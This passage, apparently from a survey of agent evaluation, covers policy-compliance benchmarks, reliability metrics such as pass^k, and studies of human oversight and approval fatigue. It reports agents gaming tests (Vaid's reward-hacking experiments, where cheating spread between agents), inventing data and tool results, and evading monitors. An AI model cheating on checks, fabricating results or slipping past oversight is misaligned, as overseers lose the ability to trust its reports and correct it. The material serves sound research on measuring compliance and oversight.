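| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager appears the most compliant in the last column because, according to the researchers, it seldom got far enough for the rules to apply. About 70% of all violations concerned consent or strict execution. One agent, asked only to create an account for "Green Solutions Inc.", also filled in contact details that it had made up.

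Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on those with the most rules, while plain completion hardly changed. The score would fall even if extra rules didn't confuse the agents, because each rule is another chance to fail. Agents completed about 24% of tasks, so a score of 18.2% means that roughly three in four completions kept the single rule. If every further rule carried the same independent risk, 0.75⁵, or 24%, of completions would keep five rules, for a score of about 6%. Levy and colleagues conclude from the fall that agents cannot cope with many constraints at once, but the agents did slightly better than this estimate. A comparison between two agents is therefore fair only if their tasks have similar numbers of rules.

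### Fixed checks and LLM judges

Some violations can be detected without reading the agent's trace. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench includes tasks in which the agent must refuse a request. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the benchmark scores these tasks by the final state of the database and by statements that must be true of the conversation. If the agent made the forbidden change anyway, the change shows up in the database. A skipped identity check does not, so a person or an automated judge has to look for it in the trace.

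One option is a fixed check, a small program that searches the agent's log for required calls, forbidden calls and their order. It gives the same result every time, but somebody has to write it. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) automates the writing. A language model reads part of a manual and writes checks for a particular task. Separately, it writes a model of which actions the manual allows in each situation. A logic solver then searches for traces that one accepts and the other rejects. Each mismatch points to a mistake in the checks or the model, which the system tries to repair. Of 703 candidate tests, 285 passed this process and a final human inspection. They cover six fields, with manuals of up to 16,644 words.

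None of the six models that Anand and colleagues tested reached very high compliance. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved an expected tool call missing from the trace. A call with the wrong arguments also counts as missing, so not all of these were skipped steps. Fixed checks can fail an agent that has followed its rules. If the shop's agent must record the reason for each refund and the check looks for "damaged item", an agent that writes "arrived broken" fails. The researchers had to remove some of their generated tests because the checks required exact strings.

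ST-WebAgentBench has a similar difficulty with consent. All its checks are fixed, and it checks an agent's request for permission by measuring how similar the text is to a template. The agent sees the template beforehand, which helps, but a clear request in unusual words could still fail.

An LLM judge can recognise that "arrived broken" means the same as "damaged item". It can also assess rules that can't be checked by searching a log, such as a rule that the agent must give the true reason for a refusal. Anand and colleagues argue that judges are unreliable on strict order, preconditions and forbidden actions in long traces. For example, if the agent must verify identity before every refund, a judge assessing a conversation with three refunds and forty tool calls may detect an identity check near the start but miss that the customer then switched accounts. A fixed check can compare the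 account numbers and the positions of the calls.

Cao and colleagues, who used GPT-5 as the judge, report the best figures on agreement with people. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen verdicts, or 89.3%. For actions that the judge called harmful or disallowed, the researchers also compared the trace with the list of actions the task required, which confirmed 155 of 171 verdicts. Some of the false alarms concerned wording, which judges should be good at assessing. For example, the judge flagged an agent for using "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable".

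An error rate of this size matters more as agents improve. The refund agent committed 20 violations in 1,000 opportunities. A judge that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 will report 67 violations, of which 49 are false. The agent's measured compliance drops from 98% to 93.3% because of the false flags. If a shop compared two good agents this way, the difference in their scores could easily reflect how often each one's phrasing causes judging errors.

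Training a system to satisfy a judge can make the judge's verdicts a less reliable measure of that system's performance. *PROBE* trains an auditing model to provoke violations in another agent and rewards it according to an LLM judge's verdicts. The paper reports over-optimisation, meaning that the auditing model learned to get higher scores from the judge than its real performance justified.

Sometimes an agent fails a compliance test because the policy is at fault. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build agents, includes 50 compliance cases with official answers. Its developers used a language model to check whether each answer followed from the written policy, and only 28 did. The policy defined its terms more narrowly than the dataset that supplied the answers. Some of the 22 failures may be the checking model's own errors, but an auditor should still settle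 what the policy requires in a sample of cases before blaming an agent for getting them wrong.

For the refund agent, fixed checks should cover amounts, order and forbidden calls, and a judge should assess what the agent tells customers. People should then read a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, because missed violations appear only in the unflagged ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used a similar combination to detect cheating by coding agents. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models then read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the rest. The models were not told which experimental group each submission came from. They confirmed 78% of the flags in the first experiment and, after Vaid revised the program, at least 99% in the next six. Because language models did the reading, these figures measure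 agreement between two automated methods.

### A clean agent among cheating ones

Vaid tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The experiments are directly relevant to compliance rates because testers often run an agent alone, while companies increasingly let agents share files, records and chats.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises a test input and returns the expected answer. An agent that could not complete the task was to write "ABORT" and explain why. Because no honest agent could pass all the tests, completion under policy would have been zero for every agent. Vaid instead measured the share of agents that cheated, which is one minus the share of clean runs.

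Across 17 experiments, Vaid ran 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of them on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label that said whether the system had accepted it. These are the results for gpt-5.6-luna, from several experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
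| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

An auditor who tested this model on its own would have reported 93% clean runs. When the model could see a cheat that had been accepted, only 6% of runs were clean, even though the rule against cheating was the same. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

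Even in the first round, when the record was still empty and gave no example to follow, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they received that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

Cheating partly carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the difference disappeared.

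Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. No submission carried a label. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. When honest agents gave warnings, the final share was 12%. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

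Two other OpenAI models also cheated more when they could see a single accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, and that of gpt-5.6-terra went up from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Testing an agent alone therefore cannot show whether it will also keep to the rules in a group.

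All of these tasks were programming problems with no honest way to pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Customer-service agents, which can usually finish their work honestly, might be less likely to copy another agent's cheating. The shop could test this by giving its refund agent a case history in which another agent split a $180 refund into two payments of $90 and the system marked the case "resolved". If the agent then starts splitting refunds, its compliance rate from solo tests does not apply to how the shop uses it.

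## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

Completion and compliance rates are averages over many runs. An average of 90% could describe an agent that handles nine kinds of request perfectly and always fails at the tenth, or one that occasionally fails at every kind. A business using the first agent can send the tenth kind of request to staff, but a business using the second can't tell which conversations to check. A reliable agent gives the same acceptable result when a task is repeated, when a customer words it differently or when a tool fails.

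### Success on every attempt

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the metric pass^k in *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark that Cao and colleagues later used. It measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. The similarly named pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a tester can generate eight programs and keep the one that works, but not tasks such as paying a refund, where a shop can't make several attempts and keep the best one.

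To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), the share of all sets of k runs that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten runs, pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%. The tester then averages these estimates over all tasks.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its average chance of solving the same task on all of eight attempts (pass^8) was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for the model, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸), so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

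The same effect makes a published average hard to interpret. These three invented agents all succeed 90% of the time:

| How the successes are spread | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% success on every task | 90% | 0.9⁸ = 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ = 58% |
| Nine tenths of the tasks always succeed, one tenth never do | 90% | 90% |

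An average success rate of 90% is therefore compatible with any pass^8 from 43% to 90%. An auditor needs to run each task repeatedly to find out where an agent falls in that range.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of 18 models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times.

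| Model | Average | pass^20 | pass^20 ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

The ratio in the last column comes from *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of τ-bench for Southeast Asian languages. One can read it as the chance that an agent that has succeeded at a task once will succeed 19 more times. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on the average but by 30 on pass^20. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so it would have looked excellent in a demonstration that allowed retries. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs made valid changes to the database and ended normally, with no error to alert anyone.

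### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Repeated success is only part of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) derives four dimensions of agent reliability from how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess it. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
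|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps one would have to edit to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the relative variation in cost, time and calls |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests (three metrics) | Accuracy under the changed condition ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
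| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 0 or 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity in tasks with a violation |

Unlike pass^k, outcome consistency gives an agent that fails a task every time a score of 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. The researchers wanted to separate consistency from ability, and a predictable failure is at least easy to plan around. The score also depends on the number of runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but on average it will score 0.2 with five runs and 0.05 with 20, because the observed success rate usually differs from 50%. Auditors should therefore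 compare these scores only between tests with the same number of runs.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but leave safety out, because an average could hide rare, severe failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which builds on their metrics, gives no overall score and has testers set minimum results before the runs begin.

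The experiments covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers excluded the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors, such as wrong answer keys. Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They acknowledge that agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those in the experiments.

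Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low even in recent models. Agents tended to take the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, which matters when, for example, an identity check must come before a payment. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do the same task in more ways.

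The researchers accept that an agent that never fails is consistent by definition, but they argue that current agents are too far from that point for reliability to follow from better performance alone. Some of their metrics do rise with accuracy. For example, an agent that always states its true success rate as its confidence gets a Brier score of 0.76 if it succeeds 60% of the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. More accurate models therefore had an advantage on these metrics, which makes the small improvement in reliability more surprising. However, this finding comes from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and from models that have since had successors.

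### Reworded requests and failing tools

To test robustness to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments typical of real users. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers' plausible explanation is that a customer-service agent has few tools, so a slight misreading usually leads to the same actions, while on the open web it can make the agent run a different search.

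Most models had little trouble with changes to data formats, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00". They also had little trouble with tool faults, although the test disrupted 20% of tool calls with problems such as timeouts and server errors. The researchers call it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but not with rewording.

Their published pseudocode suggests a simpler explanation. The software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts, so a fault survives all three with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. If the experiment ran as the pseudocode describes, only about 2% of calls ended in a fault that the agent had to handle. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting 10% of tool calls was enough to lower performance noticeably. The near-perfect scores for fault robustness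 are therefore weak evidence.

Recovery also depends on the scaffold. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compared two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model in three software set-ups. When tools failed, the larger model kept no larger a share of its normal score than the smaller one did. Judging by these results, error handling in the scaffold may matter more than model size. Some scaffolds simply retry the failed tool. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions a Google plugin that does so up to three times. Retrying can be dangerous for a refund agent, because it can't tell from a timeout whether the payment went through and might pay the customer twice. An auditor should check the payment ledger after each injected timeout.

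Tools can also fail without an error message, for example by returning only part of a record. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents sometimes invent results even when they can see an error message. To test for this, the shop could have its order database return half an order and see whether the agent asks for the rest or makes it up.

### Easy questions, sixteen answers

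*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests repetition and rewording together. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its strictest metric is the chance that a model gives 16 correct answers in a row, four to each question in a family. The models answered single questions without tools, so the results are not about agents, but an agent that misreads an image or miscounts items will carry the mistake into its later steps.

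| Model | Single-try accuracy | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter metric. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large over repeated tries. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on sixteen.

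If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly across questions, its chance of 16 correct answers out of 16 would have been 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. Its actual rate was much higher because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A single run is enough to catch the questions a model always fails, but a tester may need many runs to find those it fails only sometimes.

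Giving models more time to reason helped a great deal with text and symbols but much less with images. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on all 16 answers, so the scores don't show that people are more consistent than models. Refusals count as failures, and without them Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4%.

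### Whether stated confidence matches success

An unreliable agent would be easier to use if it could identify which of its results were doubtful. This requires both calibration and discrimination, which people often confuse. Calibration means that the agent's confidence matches how often it is right, for example that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination means that it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails.

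Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests, gets 900 right and reports 90% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but the shop can't tell from the confidence scores which 100 requests to check. If staff review 100 requests at random, they will find about 10 of the errors on average. With perfect discrimination, the 100 requests with the lowest confidence would be the 100 errors.

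Agents tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a success rate of 77% but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

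Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished a task. Calibration had improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and Claude Opus 4.7 was even underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination had not clearly improved on GAIA. On τ-bench it was generally better in newer models, but for most models, choosing the tasks with the highest confidence worked no better than choosing at random. With only 26 tasks, a good agent fails so few that any measure of discrimination is uncertain.

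*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence can help rank cases but should not be read as a probability until it is corrected against real outcomes. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, make such a correction using features of the whole trace and report better calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks. The shop could start with a cruder method by grouping past refunds by stated confidence, counting the errors in each group and sending the worst groups to staff.

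### How many clean runs an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor runs the refund agent 300 times and sees no failures. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. So 300 clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%.

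*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this the rule of three, after work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and applies it to tests for harmful outputs. The largest test suite it reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so even a run with no harmful outputs would only support a harmful-output rate below about 0.14%.

A few failures raise the number of runs considerably. By the exact binomial calculation, the claim "below 1%" needs these numbers:

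| Failures observed | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The shop's earlier result of four missed identity checks in 500 conversations is an observed failure rate of 0.8%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.8%.

An auditor must choose a row before seeing the results. If the auditor plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then continues to 473, the agent gets another chance to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and more often with further extensions. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing trained control systems, recommends adding runs in stages to save effort. This is legitimate if the auditor uses bounds that stay valid however often they check the results, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does.

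The same paper shows that testing quickly becomes impractical for very rare failures. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. Fewer runs are needed if some failures can first be ruled out in another way. If the payment tool makes an unverified refund impossible in 90% of conversations, then 300 clean runs drawn from the other 10% support a failure rate below 1% in those conversations, and therefore below 0.1% overall (10% × 1%).

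### From test runs to real customers

All these bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the test cases are a fair sample of real ones. Testers often violate the first assumption by reusing scenarios. If 300 clean runs consist of 30 scenarios with ten nearly identical runs each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent runs, which would raise the bound from 1% to as much as 10%.

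*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the variance of an agent's average success rate over M tasks, each run N times, as (τ² + s²/N) ÷ M. τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and s² is the average variance from run to run within a task. More runs per task reduce only s²/N.

For the agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the rest, τ² is 0.01 and s² is 0.08. With 300 different tasks, run once each, the standard error of its average is 1.7 percentage points. With ten tasks, run 30 times each, it is 3.6 points, and more runs of those ten tasks could not bring it below 3.2. But an auditor can't calculate pass^8 from the 300 single runs, because it requires at least eight runs of each task. An auditor with a limited budget has to choose between a more precise average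 and a measure of consistency.

In real use, failures also cluster. A single outage or faulty update can affect every conversation that day, and agents can copy one another's violations, as Vaid's agents did.

A fair sample of tasks is even harder to obtain. Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which assumes we know what demands the system will face. Rabanser and colleagues point out that no list of these demands exists for agents, which may meet any web page, tool or instruction. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

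Suppose the refund agent fails in 0.5% of ordinary refunds and 10% of disputed ones. If disputes make up 5% of the test, the overall failure rate is just under 1%. If a faulty product then raises disputes to 40% of conversations, the failure rate becomes 4.3%, although the agent hasn't changed. The shop can calculate this increase in advance if the auditor reports ordinary and disputed refunds separately and the test includes enough disputes. A test of 300 conversations would include only 15, which may be too few for a reliable estimate.

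## Measuring whether people stay informed and in control

Compliance and reliability scores describe the agent, but whether it is human-centred also depends on its effects on people. People who use or supervise an agent should understand what it does, be able to stop or correct it, and still have real choices. People affected by it should be treated fairly and have a way to contest the result. Researchers have proposed metrics for most of these requirements, though all the metrics have gaps.

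| Demand | Proposed metric | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Share of the agent's errors that a person finds | People can miss an error for other reasons, such as haste |
| Power to stop or correct | Share of planted improper actions that get through; time from action to fix | No accepted threshold |
| Real choices | Scores for how well an assistant supports its user's agency | Covers single chatbot replies, not an agent's actions |
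| Fair treatment | Differences between groups in decisions and errors | The metrics can contradict one another |
| Ability to contest | None that measures it directly | Explanations serve as a stand-in |

### Having a control and having one that works

An operator can easily document that a control exists. CHAI's catalogue entry "Human Oversight and Intervention Configuration" records whether an agent's set-up includes human input, correction or approval, but it gives no benchmark. A shop with a stop button and an approval step could complete the entry even if the button had never worked. Similarly, a log of approvals can show that an authorised person clicked "approve" but not that the person read the request.

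Suppose the shop's agent sends staff 1,000 refund requests above $100, and 10 of them are improper. The approver refuses 4 of the improper requests and 20 of the proper ones. That makes 24 refusals, so the approval rate is 97.6%. Yet 6 of the 10 improper requests get through, a miss rate of 60%.

The approval rate reveals nothing about the miss rate. The first three approvers in this table all refuse 24 requests:

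| Approver | Improper requests refused | Proper requests refused | Approval rate | Miss rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every improper request | 10 | 14 | 97.6% | 0% | 98.6% |
| The shop's approver | 4 | 20 | 97.6% | 60% | 97.4% |
| Catches none | 0 | 24 | 97.6% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |

The share of correct decisions is even more misleading. Because 99% of the requests are proper, the person who approves everything unread gets the best score.

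CHAI cites research that uses signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell improper requests from proper ones, from response bias, which is how readily the person refuses any request. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(share of improper requests refused) − z(share of proper requests refused), where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The shop's approver refuses 40% of improper requests and 2% of proper ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. A colleague who refuses 80% and 20% has a d′ of about 1.7. The colleague lets through only 2 improper requests instead of 6, but does so by refusing more readily, not by telling the requests apart better, and turns away 198 customers with proper claims. A shop should therefore report both shares.

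### Planted test cases

In real work, nobody knows in advance which 10 requests are improper, but a tester can estimate the miss rate by planting improper requests among the real ones and counting how many get through. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies that use agents in their own research should plant flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, and count those that pass both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airports already project fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the tester but not to the laboratory.

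At two minutes per request, reviewing 100 planted cases would take an approver only a little over three hours. Planting enough cases for a precise estimate without making them conspicuous is harder. If an approver misses 6 of 10 planted requests, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 90%. With 60 misses in 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. But adding 100 planted cases to the shop's 1,000 requests would raise the improper share from 1% to 10%, which might make the approver more alert than usual. To plant only one case per 100 real requests, the shop would have to spread the 100 cases over 10,000 real requests.

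The tester also has to write believable cases and make sure that no money moves when someone approves one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates the feasibility of a related test, in which an AI system is told to try to sabotage research, as low to moderate because the test needs a realistic copy of the working environment. Pistillo and colleagues point out that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the real miss rate is probably higher than the measured one.

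Speed also matters for a stop button. Pistillo and colleagues would add up the delays from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A company that measured only the time to review would have reported 18 minutes. In those 2.5 hours, a refund agent making one payment a minute could send about 150 more payments.

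A sudden rise in flags can also overwhelm the reviewers. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitors flag each week. At that pace, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take about two years to review, although the company could presumably review faster in an emergency.

### How much people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a planted-case experiment on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which in manual mode asks permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts,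 a decline known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that replaces the prompts, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have let through 110. If the two had missed commands independently of each other, the testers would have caught about 16. An auditor therefore can't calculate the combined miss rate from separate tests of each layer and has to plant cases that go through both.

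These figures have several limitations. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, although they knew someone was evaluating them. The article also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked harmless commands by mistake, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

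Another problem besides fatigue is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to raise an alert, participants who had the aid missed 41% of the problems, compared with 3% for those without one.

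Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, looked for similar lapses among people using a coding agent. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, which the automatic checks did not reveal. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

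The researchers separate perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what checks they made) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). Confidence barely differed between fixed and missed defects, so asking approvers whether they feel in control would be a poor metric. Behaviour was a somewhat better guide. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable indicators.

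Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily help them catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they read a detailed record of an agent's steps. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Using their confidence to measure their understanding would therefore have overstated the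 interface's benefit.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. It is more revealing that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

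That is plausible, but interruptions are not always supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. A count of interruptions also leaves out every problem the user failed to notice.

The same study estimates that 73% of tool calls made through Anthropic's API have a person involved in some way. The estimate is based on Claude's classification of the calls and measures only whether a control seems to exist.

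In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in these projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. They also wrote fewer comments on agents' code, falling from 1.01 per review at the start to 0.79 at the end.

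Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers who began to approve more also commented less. But that would also happen if the agents' code had improved, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out. A study could test this by planting faults in the code. If reviewers caught fewer of them over time, better code could not be the reason.

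Response time may also be a poor measure of care. In the study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, most likely because submissions waited longer in the queue.

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described paying less attention as permission requests became familiar, while another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. In the accompanying survey, 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. Approving requests is also only part of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. A developer who blocks access to the payment system before the agent starts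 may never need to refuse a payment, so a count of refusals would make that developer look inactive.

### Whether an assistant leaves choices to the user

People can also lose control gradually by leaving more of their decisions to an assistant. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency in *HumanAgencyBench* as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. They test six behaviours that they think support it.

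| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accept a user's unusual values instead of steering the user away from them | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement even if the user didn't ask | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
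| Encourage learning | Help a student reach the answer without giving it away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to act as, say, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, selected a varied set of 500 from those, and sent them to 25 models. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies by deducting points from ten. In one test, a statistics student asks to be guided through a puzzling result rather than given a direct explanation. A reply that gives the answer anyway loses seven points, and one that asks no guiding questions loses four.

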